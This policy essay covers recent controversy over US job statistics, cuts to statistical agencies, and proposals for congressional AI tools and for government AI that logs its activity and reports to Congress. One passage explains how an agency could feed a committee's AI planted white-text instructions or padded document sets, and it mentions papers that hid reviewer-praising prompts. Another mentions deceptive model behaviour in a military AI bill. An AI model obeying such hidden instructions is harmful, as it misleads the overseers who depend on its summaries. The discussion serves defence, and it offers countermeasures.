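On 1 August 2025 BLS reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its estimates for May from 144,000 to 19,000 and for June from 147,000 to 14,000, a total reduction of 258,000 (Calculated Risk, *July Employment Report*, 2025). Trump called the revisions a "major mistake" (Bloomberg Tax, *Biggest Job Revisions Since 2020 Expose Pitfall of Economic Data*, 2025). The same day he dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, who was in the second year of her fixed term. He accused her of manipulating the report but offered no evidence (Mutikani, *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*, 2026).

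Revisions are a normal part of the survey. Each month BLS asks about 121,000 businesses and government agencies how many people are on their payrolls. It publishes a first estimate after collecting answers for 10 to 16 days. In 2024 about 60% of participating employers had replied by then, and about 91% by the third estimate two months later. The Congressional Research Service's *Current Employment Survey Monthly Revisions* (2025) puts the average revision since 2003 at 51,000 jobs, up or down. Government employers, who often reply late, accounted for nearly half of the revisions to May and June, mostly in state and local education.

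The revisions look large because the monthly change is a small difference between two large numbers. The United States has about 160 million payroll jobs, so the revision for May lowered that month's estimated growth from 0.09% to 0.01%.

BLS also can't survey firms that have only just opened, so it uses a model to estimate the jobs they add and the jobs lost when other firms close. That model supplied more than 70% of the private job gains BLS published for the year to March 2025, according to *Measuring Payroll Employment* (Decker, 2026). Once a year, BLS corrects its job total against the tax records that nearly all employers file with their states. The correction for March 2025 removed 862,000 jobs, or 0.5%, before seasonal adjustment, as reported by 93.5 The Lloyd. The preliminary correction for March 2026 was only 79,000 jobs, or 0.1%, according to BLS's *Current Employment Statistics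 Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026).

Decker, an economist at the Federal Reserve, finds that revisions tend to be small but have grown in recent years, so critics of BLS had a reasonable complaint about accuracy. But larger revisions do not show that anybody faked the numbers, and McEntarfer, as commissioner, had little opportunity to do so. The commissioner has no part in producing the estimates and sees them only shortly before their release, according to the American Statistical Association's *Statements Supporting Official Statistics* (2025).

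Trump first chose E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist and critic of BLS, to replace her. Antoni had advocated publishing jobs data quarterly instead of monthly, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's BLS Pick to Contend With Leadership Vacuum, Staff Losses*. Some Republicans objected, and Trump withdrew the nomination. He then chose Brett Matsumoto, a BLS economist on leave at the White House. In June 2026, Matsumoto told senators he did not believe BLS had fabricated its data, the Miami Herald reported.

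The Senate confirmed Matsumoto by 51 votes to 47 on 7 August. That morning, four days before he took office, BLS had published its largest downward revisions since the ones that led to McEntarfer's dismissal. Matsumoto has promised that career staff will approve any change of method and that BLS will announce it in advance. Mutikani found no evidence of manipulation before or after the dismissal, and BLS has reported job losses in several months of Trump's second term.

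### False figures

Some governments have falsified their statistics. In Argentina, commerce secretary Guillermo Moreno asked which shops the national statistics institute used for its price index. Graciela Bevacqua, who ran the index, refused to tell him because the law kept the shops' names confidential. The government removed her in early 2007, and official inflation soon fell far below the rates that private economists and some provincial statistics offices measured.

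In 2011 Argentina's government fined consultants who published inflation estimates higher than the official figures. Opposition members of Congress then began announcing the average of the consultants' estimates each month, relying on their parliamentary immunity. The International Monetary Fund censured Argentina over its data in 2013, and a new government replaced the official price index in 2016.

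In 2009, Greece told the European Union that its 2008 deficit had been 5% of GDP. A new government raised that figure to 7.7% that October, and by November 2010 it had reached 9.4%. The European Commission blamed poor methods and political interference. A bad forecast can't explain the change, because 2008 was already over when Greece first reported the figure. Greek legislators had been voting on budgets without knowing how much the government was borrowing.

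### Missing figures

American legislators have much better evidence that official statistics are being neglected than that they are being falsified. Pierson and colleagues report that all 13 principal statistical agencies have lost staff since January 2025. The table gives their figures for five agencies, and the information on BLS's discontinued price indexes comes from Mutikani.

| Agency | Change in staff, 2024 to mid-2026 | Change in budget since 2009, after inflation | One result or warning sign |
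|---|---|---|---|
| BLS | −20% | −21% | Stopped publishing about 350 producer price indexes |
| Census Bureau | −19% | −9% (current surveys) | Cut its 2026 census test from five sites to two |
| Agricultural statistics | −40% | −24% (surveys) | Only 38% of farmers answered the March 2026 planting survey |
| Education statistics | −88% | −10% | Has 25 of 74 studies and tools inactive |
| Social Security research office | −69% | −39% | Uncertain future as a statistical agency |

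The inactive education studies covered school crime, teachers and homeschooling, among other subjects. Congress had provided $315 million for education statistics and assessments in fiscal year 2025, but the department and OMB agreed to spend only $154 million. The statistics agency's parent institute apparently spent more of that year's money in May 2026, but it is unclear whether any went to statistics. Withholding money can therefore also deprive legislators of the figures they need to judge the department.

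The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has no unemployment rate for October 2025, the first month it has ever missed, because a 43-day government shutdown stopped it from surveying households. The American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025) reports that BLS also suspended about 15% of the price sample for its inflation index in 72 areas, on top of earlier cuts. A 15% cut to a random sample increases the sampling error by only about 8% (1 ÷ √0.85). The national inflation rate can remain reliable despite that increase, but figures for a single city are less reliable because they are based on far fewer prices.

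Congress shares the blame. Budgets for nine of the agencies, excluding the periodic censuses, fell by 19% after inflation between 2009 and 2026, under presidents of both parties. For 2026, though, Trump requested a much deeper cut than Congress enacted.

### Sound figures that people distrust

Andreas Georgiou took over the Greek statistics office in August 2010 and revised the estimate of the 2009 deficit from 13.6% to 15.4% of GDP. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, accepted the new figure without reservation. Greek prosecutors still charged him with inflating the deficit, and critics said the higher figure had justified harsher austerity. In 2017 a court gave him a two-year suspended sentence for publishing the figures without a vote by his board, even though European standards leave that decision to the head of the office. The courts finally cleared him of inflating the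 deficit in 2019. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Greece had denied him a fair hearing in the case about the board vote.

Prosecuting a statistician for publishing an accurate figure gives their successor a reason to publish one that suits the government. It also helps ministers dismiss the accurate figure when a legislator cites it.

Trump's accusation could have had a similar effect, but the evidence that it reduced public trust is weak. The American Statistical Association's *Assessing and Monitoring the Health of Federal Statistics* found that 55% of American adults tended to trust federal statistics in June 2025 and 51% did in September 2026, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Response to the household survey behind the unemployment rate fell to a record low of 64% in November 2025, but response rates had been falling for years. The payroll survey's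 rate fell from about 58% before 2020 to 43% in 2024, before Trump returned to office.

Response to the agricultural agency's March planting survey fell from 44% to 38% in a year, and the chair of its statistics board blamed a growing trust gap with farmers. The agency plans to enlarge the sample for its June survey by about 35%. If the sample had been 10,000 farmers, it would grow to 13,500, and a 38% response rate would produce 5,130 replies instead of 3,800. The estimate would be more precise, but no less biased if the farmers who distrust the agency plant different crops from those who answer.

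### What private data can catch

The economist Alberto Cavallo exposed Argentina's false inflation figures with prices from supermarket websites. His method had four steps:

1. Every day, software downloaded the price of each product on a large supermarket's website.
2. It calculated how much each price had changed and averaged the changes within categories.
3. It combined the categories using official data on how much households spend on each.
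4. Cavallo did the same for Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela.

From October 2007 to March 2011, his index for Argentina rose by about 20% a year, while the official index rose by about 8%. In the other four countries, online and official inflation were close. Without those countries for comparison, the government could have argued that supermarket websites were a poor guide to inflation.

Some of Argentina's public debt rose with the official inflation index, so the government saved money by understating inflation. At those rates, an investor whose 100 pesos should have grown to 189 over three and a half years would have received 131.

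Private data work less well for other statistics. Supermarket websites don't list rents or doctors' fees, and no website counts the people looking for work. Payroll companies have data only on their own clients, so they need official counts to make their samples represent the whole economy. Cavallo also needed official data on household spending. If the official surveys stopped, private estimates would gradually become less reliable.

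Smaller lies are also harder to catch. Suppose an administration secretly added 50,000 jobs to every monthly estimate. One month's addition would be no larger than an ordinary revision. After a year the total would be 600,000 jobs too high, or about 0.4%, and the annual comparison with tax records would reveal a gap. State governments collect those records, which makes them hard for the administration to falsify. But the gap wouldn't prove fraud, because the estimate for March 2025 was off by even more, with no evidence of tampering. To tell fraud from error, a committee would need the employers' original answers and a log of who had changed the calculations.

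### Better data for the executive than for the public

The executive could let public statistics deteriorate and still know a great deal about the economy. Tax, benefit and payroll records cover far more people than any survey, and AI makes them easier to combine. A labour secretary might learn within a week which counties were losing jobs. Congress, meanwhile, will wait longer for one public source on local job markets, because BLS is switching its state-level survey of job openings from monthly to annual publication.

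Parts of this have already happened. In March 2025 Trump ordered agencies to share their unclassified records with officials he designated, and DOGE staff gained access to Social Security data. The Social Security research office has since shrunk from 70 people to 22. BLS has suspended outside researchers' access to its confidential data at secure research centres. But there is no public evidence that the administration uses AI on these records to track the economy, or that it cut public statistics because it had a better substitute.

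The 2018 law bars officials from using confidential survey answers for anything except statistics. It does not protect records that a department collects to run its programmes in this way, although tax and privacy laws restrict many of them. CBO has had a right to agency data since 2024 and can use it to request the same records, if it knows that the executive has combined them.

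## Can expertise and AI tools of its own make up a legislature's disadvantage?

Even if CBO obtained the executive's combined tax, benefit and payroll records, Congress would need staff to analyse them, and it employs far fewer people who could do that than it did in the early 1990s.

### Congress's own experts

| Body | Staff in 1993 | Staff in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| House committees | About 2,100 | About 1,200 |
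| GAO | About 5,000 | About 3,000 |
| Congressional Research Service | About 800 | About 600 |
| Office of Technology Assessment | About 140 | Closed in 1995 |

Federal spending grew by about 60% after inflation over the same period. Most of the staff cuts came in the mid-1990s, after Republicans won both chambers and promised to shrink Congress along with the rest of the government. GAO has since grown back to about 3,500 people. In 2025 House Republicans proposed cutting its budget almost in half, though the final law kept it level. The Congressional Research Service has about 400 analysts and attorneys, according to Legis1, a news service that covers Congress.

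Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972, when members were voting on technologies that few people outside the executive and industry understood. Committees usually requested its studies, and a board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, oversaw them. For each study, the staff assembled a panel of outside experts and interested groups, commissioned papers and sent drafts out for review. The report set out options and their likely effects, generally without recommending one. OTA published about 750 reports and papers in 23 years.

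Some studies by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) checked what the executive was telling Congress. In the 1980s OTA examined the Social Security Administration's plans for new computers, and its supporters credit that work with saving $368 million. A 1984 paper concluded that a near-perfect missile defence in space was too remote a prospect to base national policy on. The Pentagon, which was starting to build one, asked OTA to withdraw the paper, and OTA refused.

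The new Republican majority closed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in September 1995, which saved about $22 million a year. Republicans argued that GAO, the research service and universities could do the same work. Members of both parties had complained that studies took too long, often more than a year, and some conservatives still resented the missile defence paper. Congress never repealed the law that set up OTA, so it could reopen the office by funding it.

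GAO took over part of the job. Its science and technology team, created in 2019, assesses new technologies, writes two-page briefings for members and audits federal research programmes. But the team answers to the comptroller general instead of a board of legislators, so its independence depends on who gets that post.

Germany's parliament set up a similar office in 1990, and still has it. A research institute in Karlsruhe runs the office under contract, and a group with one member from each party chooses its topics, normally by consensus. Consensus gives the opposition a say but also lets the governing parties resist a study that might embarrass a minister. The arrangement suits broad studies, such as the office's 2023 report on ChatGPT, better than an inquiry into one ministry's software.

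### An AI office divided between the parties

O'Keefe proposes a Congressional AI Research Office with a permanent team of technical experts. It would have majority staff, minority staff and a shared non-partisan group. The majority would get more money, but the law would protect the minority's share. Some staff would have security clearances and secure computers for examining classified systems, and members could try out prototypes before voting on them.

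The office would run some tests itself but rely heavily on tests by the executive and outside evaluators, so its staff would need to tell a good test from a bad one. O'Keefe doesn't want Congress to depend on executive bodies such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, because the executive would then be checking itself.

Dividing the staff between the parties responds to a weakness in the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), whose evenly split board didn't stop a new majority from closing it. A party with its own experts in the office would have more reason to keep the office open. But each party might publish its own test of the same system, and members would then believe their own party's. It would probably be better for the shared staff to run the tests and the partisan staff to argue about what the results mean.

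### What staff in Congress can use

In June 2023 the U.S. House gave staff 200 licences for an AI tool in exchange for reports on how they used it, according to the Committee on House Administration. The House banned Microsoft's Copilot chatbot the following year but later reversed the decision. Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* (2025) reported that the House would make up to 6,000 licences available for a year. A speaker told a House hearing that 150 members' offices had licences by 17 December 2025 and that all remaining offices could get them from January. Committees had to write a plan for using AI before they could get licences.

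In June 2026 the House released a secure chatbot to all its staff, according to the House Chief Administrative Officer's *Semiannual Report* (2026). The House is still building a "sandbox", a protected environment where offices could try more advanced uses.

The Senate approved Copilot, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT for staff use in March 2026. 404 Media's *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot for Use* includes the full memo, which offers each employee Copilot and one free licence for either Gemini or ChatGPT. The memo suggests using Copilot to draft documents, summarise information, prepare talking points and do research. Copilot can't search the Senate's drives or email, so it can use only what a user puts into the prompt. That protects confidential files but makes Copilot a poor tool for going through thousands of documents from an agency.

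According to *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (McDaniel, 2026), Senate offices still couldn't use more advanced AI tools in September. By then, Pentagon staff had built 100,000 AI agents.

CaseCompass, a less publicised tool that the House Chief Administrative Officer is testing, may do more for oversight than the chatbots. Members' offices help constituents who have trouble with federal agencies, and CaseCompass combines these cases from different offices and uses AI to label what each is about. In the first half of 2026, constituents submitted more than 135,000 of the digital forms that let an office ask about their case, or about 300 per office.

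Suppose a faulty benefits model leads to two complaints a month in each of 435 offices. Two complaints wouldn't stand out to any one office, but 870 about the same thing would. Only 18 offices have joined the pilot, so for now the tool would show 36 of them. It also can't detect a problem that people don't know they have, such as a low score on a grant application.

### Tools in the support agencies and abroad

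The Congressional Research Service has reported the clearest test results. Members have introduced more than 15,000 bills in this Congress (Legis1), and the service, which has to summarise them, has a backlog. Over two years it tried six AI models on about 1,000 bills, producing 3,000 summaries. Fewer than 3% met its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity, its director, Karen Donfried, told a hearing in June 2026, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026).

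This result is worse than most users of these models would expect, but the 97% of summaries that failed may include some that stated every fact correctly but left out a section or sounded partisan. The test began in about 2024, so some of the models were probably well behind those available by the hearing. The service plans to test five current products in fiscal year 2027. Donfried asked for $1.6 million a year to hire five data scientists and developers and get a more specialised model that could handle confidential information.

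GAO has experimented since 2023 with a language model on its own secure systems, partly to search and organise its past reports. Brazil's Chamber of Deputies has used a set of AI tools called Ulysses since 2018. The tools classify bills by subject, find earlier bills on the same topic and group citizens' comments. In 2025 the Italian Chamber of Deputies presented three generative AI systems, one to help its staff research and analyse legislation, one to help members write amendments, and a chatbot that answers the public's questions about what members do.

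Most of these tools work on a legislature's own documents. Brazil's federal audit court, which assists Congress, uses a tool called Alice that comes closer to oversight. Alice reads the executive's procurement notices as agencies publish them and alerts auditors to possible irregularities. Alice resembles the nightly check on apportionments that a congressional committee could run.

### Questioning a rulemaking record

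*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) makes a more ambitious proposal. When an American agency makes a major rule, it compiles a record of studies, cost estimates and public comments. The Environmental Protection Agency took three years to change one number in its standard for fine-particle pollution. It received 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page explanation. Reading the comments at two minutes each would take one person about 12 working years.

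Caputo would have congressional staff question such a record through an AI system:

1. The record of every major rule goes into a database, and the AI processes it.
2. A staff member asks questions in ordinary language, such as which assumptions drive the cost estimate, what alternatives the agency considered, and which words in the statute it relies on.
3. The AI points out value judgments inside the technical analysis and shows how the conclusion changes under different ones.
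4. As it learns what each member cares about, it alerts them to new rules without being asked. For example, it might report that an agency has reinterpreted "stationary source" in a way that lets it regulate more kinds of pollution.

The third step could be especially useful. Suppose a rule costs $1 billion now and will bring $3 billion in benefits in 30 years. Economists discount future benefits, which means counting them for less the later they arrive. The benefits are worth about $1.24 billion today if discounted at 3% a year but about $390 million at 7%, so the rule looks worthwhile only at the lower rate. A member who would never read the economic appendix could still have an opinion about how much to value benefits to the next generation.

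Members now often don't learn that a disputed phrase matters until somebody sues over it, perhaps years later. An early alert would let them amend the law before a lawsuit, if they had the votes.

Caputo suggests that GAO, CBO or the Congressional Research Service could build the system. It would work best on rules, because agencies compile a record of their rulemaking knowing that a judge may review it. The water agency wouldn't have to compile a similar record of how its model ranked 900 towns. Caputo acknowledges that agencies mostly control the records that oversight depends on, and that no tool can make legislators supervise an agency if they don't want to.

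### Access, capacity and will

To check an agency, a committee needs access to the agency's records, the capacity to read and understand them, and the will to act on what it finds. AI tools mainly increase its capacity to read and understand the records.

Suppose an agency holds 10 million records relevant to an inquiry and releases 50,000. Five staff who each read 200 a day would need 50 working days to read them, while an AI system might finish overnight. But even if the system read them perfectly, the committee would have seen only 0.5% of the records. If 1,000 of the 10 million revealed a serious fault, a random release would include about five of them on average, and a carefully chosen one might include none.

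A small share of the records can still be enough if it includes the right ones. In the childcare benefits affair, the Dutch parliament would have learned more from Sandra Palmen's memo than from thousands of routine files. AI can also help a committee work out what to ask for next. It could list every attachment, spreadsheet and meeting that the 50,000 documents mention but the agency left out, which would take people weeks. The committee's second demand would then be much harder to evade, though the agency could still refuse it.

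Sometimes the records are public and the problem is reading them all. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), an independent regulator, proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some websites over others. It received about 22 million comments and put them online. That November a data scientist, Jeff Kao, used software to convert comments into numbers that represented their meaning, then grouped the similar ones. He found 1.3 million comments in favour of repeal that seemed to come from a single template, with synonyms swapped so that each looked different. A template with 10 phrases and four versions of each can produce more than a million different comments (4^10), so a person reading a few hundred might easily have missed the pattern.

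Kao published his analysis three weeks before the FCC's vote. In early December, 28 senators asked the FCC to postpone the vote over concerns about fake comments. The FCC repealed the rules anyway, by three votes to two. The Senate voted to reverse the repeal in May 2018, but the House never took up the resolution. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake, on both sides of the debate. Software had made it possible to analyze the comments before the FCC voted, but the opponents of repeal didn't control the House.

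In other cases, legislators had both the document and the time to read it. Before Congress voted in October 2002 to authorise war with Iraq, members could read a classified 92-page intelligence assessment of Iraq's weapons in a secure room. It included the State Department's doubts that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Washington Post later reported that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had read beyond the five-page summary. Bob Graham, the chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, was one of those who did, and he voted against the war. An AI summary might have made the doubts more prominent, but a senator who didn't want to hear them could have ignored the summary too.

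Legislators' will to oversee the executive depends partly on their capacity to do it. If checking an agency took an afternoon instead of a month, some of the members who now wait for complaints would find it worthwhile. But faster checks won't persuade a majority to embarrass its own president, and O'Keefe expects that even a well-funded AI office would be "unlikely to wake Congress from its current slumber".

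### How the tools could go wrong

Staff can catch the tool's wrong flags by reading the flagged documents, but the documents it misses are harder to find. Suppose the tool marks 49,000 of the 50,000 documents as harmless, and staff check 300 of those at random and find no errors. They can be about 95% confident that the tool was wrong about no more than 1% of them (3 ÷ 300), but that could still mean up to 490 missed documents.

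Some staff barely check what AI writes for them. FedScoop reported that Representative Anna Paulina Luna's office submitted a summary of an amendment in June 2026 that included the words "Claude responded". The Pentagon also wants AI to draft mandatory reports, and committee staff might use AI to summarise them. An error could then pass from one model to the other without anyone checking it against the original files.

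An agency could also exploit the committee's tool. It could add thousands of documents showing officials carefully reviewing cases, so that an overall summary would describe careful review. It could hide instructions to the tool in a file, for example in white text on a white background. In 2025 journalists found research papers with hidden instructions for AI reviewers to praise them. If the agency knew which chatbot the committee used, it could test its planned release on the same one and remove or bury documents until the summary looked harmless.

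A committee can make this harder by using more than one model, stripping hidden text from files and asking about particular decisions instead of for a general summary. Staff should also read some of the originals themselves.

Staff who use a commercial chatbot also give a company information about their investigation. Their prompts could reveal whom a committee suspects or identify a whistleblower. In 2017 and 2018, the Justice Department secretly obtained the phone and email records of two members of Congress and 43 staff from their service providers while searching for the source of leaks. Those records showed who had contacted whom but not what they said, whereas a chatbot's logs would show what staff were thinking.

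The Senate's memo says that data given to Copilot stays in Microsoft's secure government cloud, which reduces the risk from hackers. It is less clear what would happen if the executive demanded the logs. The Constitution protects members' legislative work, but Congress can object to a demand only if it learns of one. The rules for classified material were also unclear when the Senate approved its tools, according to The Spokesman-Review's *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate*. Senate Intelligence Committee staff would not discuss their policies.

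The companies that supply Congress also work for the executive, which is a much bigger customer. The Pentagon's AI platform had 1.7 million users by September 2026, while 15,000 to 19,000 people use the House's network on a given day. A company might well hesitate to build a tool for investigating its largest client. The executive can also damage a supplier that Congress relies on. For instance, House staff may use Claude, which the Pentagon spent much of 2026 trying to keep out of its own supply chain.

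Outsiders can't easily see how much Congress depends on these companies either. The *expenditure trend scan* by POPVOX, a company that makes software for legislatures, found about $2.2 million in payments labelled as Microsoft in House spending records, but no entry that named Copilot. The House may have bought Copilot centrally or received it at no extra cost.

Caputo recommends that public bodies insist on the right to audit a supplier's system and to move their data elsewhere, and that they employ people who can evaluate the system. Congress could also run a model on its own servers, which would keep sensitive prompts away from suppliers. In March 2026 the Library of Congress asked for $5.4 million for a platform where it could develop and manage models for the Congressional Research Service, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says*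 (2026). That is about a quarter of what the Office of Technology Assessment cost in 1995, without adjusting for inflation.

### Who gains from an imperfect tool

Supporters of these tools can fairly reply that even a flawed one helps people who would otherwise have nothing. In the House, the minority party usually gets about a third of a committee's staff budget and can't issue subpoenas. It relies heavily on public records, and how much its staff can read often limits its use of them.

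A tool that finds leads can also be useful with more mistakes than one that writes official summaries. If it suggests 10 leads a week and seven are wrong, a small staff can check them all in a day or two and keep the other three. The Congressional Research Service publishes its summaries for all of Congress, so it can't accept anything like that error rate. This helps explain why the service rejected nearly everything its models produced, while the office of Representative Keith Self, a Republican, uses a bill-summary tool it built itself, which the Committee on House Administration's *Chairman Steil Delivers Opening Remarks at Full Committee Hearing* describes.

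According to the Committee on House Administration, the House now has a scheme to help staff develop such tools, including ones that monitor floor debates. In testimony for the POPVOX Foundation, a non-profit that promotes technology in legislatures, Wilson (2026) asked Congress to go further by creating an office for congressional technology and a fund that would let staff at eight support agencies try AI tools on their own work. She also requested $500,000 to speed up the House's purchasing and security reviews, which can delay a small office's tool as much as a large office's.

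The money would be well spent, but some of it should go to people who know the agencies. A staff member who has followed water grants for 10 years will notice that a document release contains no emails from the week the scores changed. Someone new to the subject might accept the chatbot's summary of the release because they wouldn't know anything had happened that week.

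## Could AI systems be required to report to the legislature?

Better staff and tools help a committee only with the records it receives, and it usually requests those records after an agency has used a system for months. Congress could decide, before an agency switches a system on, what the system must record and who in Congress will see those records. In May 2026 O'Keefe went further and proposed that Congress vote on each of the most dangerous systems. The same month, O'Keefe and colleagues asked whether designers could make government AI report to Congress automatically.

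### A vote before deployment

O'Keefe compares his proposal to Senate confirmation. The Senate votes on the people who run departments, and if one AI system could do most of a department's work, its design would matter at least as much as who was in charge. He doubts that Congress could write all the rules in advance, because even a system that always obeyed the law could exploit gaps in it. Judging a particular system is easier than defining a good one in a statute.

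The process would have six steps:

1. Congress lists "Protected Use Cases", which might include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and the use of troops at home.
2. It bans AI from those uses unless a law allows it, much as the Posse Comitatus Act bars the army from domestic law enforcement.
3. It approves narrow AI (systems built for one kind of task) in advance, along with testing and development. It also funds prototypes generously, so that companies will take part despite the risk of rejection.
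4. An agency builds and tests a system, briefing the committees as it goes, and the president sends Congress a detailed application.
5. The two branches negotiate, and Congress votes on an ordinary bill that allows only that system.
6. If the bill becomes law, the agency can use the system on the agreed terms, and the committees check that it does.

The exemptions in the third step could allow agencies to use many systems without a vote. The Dutch model that scored childcare benefits was narrow AI, so it would have needed no vote even if benefits were on the list. O'Keefe is mainly trying to prevent political repression, and his proposal would do little about ordinary maladministration. The testing exemption is also risky, because many of the uses that agencies listed in 2025 were still pilots or in development. O'Keefe thinks Congress can define testing tightly enough. One simple rule would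 be that a test can't affect a real person's case.

### An application for a crime-finding system

O'Keefe imagines a system that combines data the government already holds or can buy, including intelligence, public camera footage and mortgage applications. It would look for possible crimes, obtain warrants for more information and decide whether to recommend prosecution. It would probably find thousands of unnoticed crimes, but a malicious government could also use it to investigate opponents while sparing allies.

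The application to Congress would describe the technology, the tests, the users, the permitted purposes and the reporting. With invented details, it might say that:

- the system runs on a named model and reads only the listed databases, with all test results attached;
- 200 trained investigators may use it, but political appointees may not;
- investigators may look for fraud above $1 million, but may not start from a person's name;
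- the software records every search and sends the committees monthly totals;
- the agency may fix security flaws, but needs a new vote to add another type of crime;
- the approval ends after two years, or immediately if the agency breaks any of these terms.

The rule about names may matter more than the tests. Suppose testers give the system 10,000 pairs of made-up files that differ only in party membership, and it flags members of both parties equally often. An official could still enter only the names of the president's opponents. Some of them might have committed crimes, and defendants find it hard to prove that prosecutors singled them out.

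### Vetoes and delays

The ban would first have to survive the veto that Rozenshtein warns about. Once it was in place, though, the president would be the one who needed a bill. Both chambers would have to pass it, and 41 senators could block it with a filibuster. That would protect the public from a bad system but also let a minority block a good one.

O'Keefe accepts that gridlock could keep useful technology out of government, but replies that Congress has made decisions this detailed before. Early Congresses set the number of troops and their daily rations, and members still involve themselves in individual weapons programmes. These examples show that Congress can handle detail, but not that it can do so quickly. In September 2026 Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

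If a vote took nine months and the supplier released a new model every four months, Congress would approve a model that was already two versions old. Congress could reduce the problem by guaranteeing each application a vote within, say, 60 days. It could also let the agency switch to a newer model that passed the same tests.

### What earlier notice laws achieved

Congress more often requires only notice, which lets the executive go ahead unless Congress stops it. The president must give 30 days' notice of most large arms sales, or 15 days for close allies. Congress can pass a resolution against a sale, but the president can veto it, and Congress has never blocked a sale this way. In May 2019 the Trump administration declared an emergency to skip the waiting period for 22 sales worth about $8 billion, mostly to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Congress passed three resolutions against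 them, Trump vetoed all three, and the Senate failed to override the vetoes.

An informal step has worked better: the State Department shows planned sales to the leaders of the foreign affairs committees before giving formal notice, and by custom it waits while they raise concerns. Senators used this waiting period to hold up the sale of F-16 fighters to Turkey until January 2024, when Turkey ratified Sweden's membership of NATO. But the administration can abandon the custom, as it did in February 2025, when it gave formal notice of more than $7 billion in arms sales to Israel while the senior Democrat on the House committee was still reviewing them.

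Presidents must also notify Congress of covert action. In January 1986 President Reagan approved secret arms sales to Iran in a document that told the CIA not to inform Congress. Legislators found out in November, after a Lebanese magazine published the story. The law required "timely" notice, and the Justice Department argued that this left the timing almost entirely to the president. Congress tightened the law in 1991 but still allowed late notice if the president explained the delay. Cases where notification worked are harder to count because the operations are secret. *Time* reported in 2004 that the Bush administration had scaled back a plan for secret aid to candidates in Iraq's election after members of Congress objected.

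A notice rule also needs a penalty. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without the 30 days' notice the law requires. In September a judge ruled that he had broken the law but didn't reinstate them, partly because he could have given notice and dismissed them again.

### Bills on military AI

Several Senate bills of 2026 would require the Pentagon to log its use of AI or give notice of it. One of the most detailed is the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on 2 June. It covers "high-consequence" uses such as lethal targeting, cyber operations and the analysis of people in the United States. A senior official would have to approve each application in writing. The armed services committees would get 15 days' notice of a deployment or, in "extraordinary circumstances", notice within 48 hours after it.

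The notice rule applies only to the first deployment in each category, so the Pentagon might not have to announce its second targeting system. The bill also requires logs good enough to support oversight and investigations, but the logging clause doesn't specify who keeps them or whether a committee may read them. Contractors would have seven days to report unexpected deceptive behaviour by a model, and the Pentagon another seven to tell Congress, so a committee could learn about it two weeks after the company did.

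The table also covers other proposals described in Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). The information about the five-day notice in Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill comes from a summary on congress.wiki.

| Proposal | Logs, notice or approval | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Gillibrand's bill | Logs, 15 days' notice and incident reports | In committee; no co-sponsors at its launch |
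| Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act | Five-day notice when the Pentagon waives a ban on autonomous killing | Introduced in March; the Senate committee's defence bill includes its bans, without the waiver |
| Coons and Reed's bill | Notice before some weapons can skip reviews, if Congress doesn't object | The Senate committee's defence bill draws on it |
| Senate committee's defence bill | A register of failures of military AI | Awaiting a vote of the full Senate in mid-October |
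| House defence bill | An incident-reporting programme, and a policy update on audit and traceability | Passed the House |

Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026) reported that Gillibrand planned to offer parts of her bill as amendments to the defence bill. By mid-October the full House and a Senate committee had approved different versions of the defence bill, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Vincent's *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026) reported that a bill to require new reports from the Pentagon's large AI contractors appeared only that month. The previous year's defence act already contained a provision on waivers for autonomous weapons, according to LawAI, where O'Keefe works.

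The Coons and Reed bill comes closest to requiring approval. If its wording lets a single committee object, the rule would probably conflict with the Supreme Court's *Chadha* decision, which bars legislative vetoes. If an objection requires a new law, the president could veto that law. None of these proposals appears to require a vote on each system, and they don't cover the FBI, so the FBI could run the crime-finding system without telling Congress.

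### Reports from the system itself

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest four ways AI could help Congress supervise the executive, but they pose these as research questions and leave the details open. The table gives one possible version of each. GAO would check the records.

| Idea | What the system records | Who can alter it | Who receives it | What happens if it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live updates to committees | Daily totals of decisions, refusals and human overrides, and every change of model or instructions | The agency can add corrections but not delete anything | The committee's chair and senior minority member | After three days, people take over the decisions |
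| Automatic compliance with subpoenas | Prompts, outputs and model versions for each case | The agency can mask passages it claims are privileged | The committee, with a list of what the agency masked | GAO copies the records itself |
| Alerts about apparent illegality | The instruction, the law it may break and what the system did next | Nobody, though officials can attach a reply | The inspector general and the committee, simultaneously | A missed weekly test alert suspends the system |
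| Audits that keep secrets | The tests, the results and the exact model version | GAO's auditors | Auditors see everything; the committee gets the conclusions | Permission to use the system lapses a year after the last audit |

The last column matters because the executive may stop reporting. When OMB took down its apportionment database in 2025, no other government activity stopped as a result. But the penalty for not reporting shouldn't fall on the public. If a benefits system stopped reporting, the agency should keep paying claims and suspend only the automated refusals.

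Whether a system sends an alert depends on whose reading of the law it uses. OMB thinks a pocket rescission is legal and GAO thinks it isn't, so a system that followed OMB would send no alert about one. Congress could require an alert whenever an instruction conflicts with a published court ruling or GAO decision, even if the agency's lawyers disagree.

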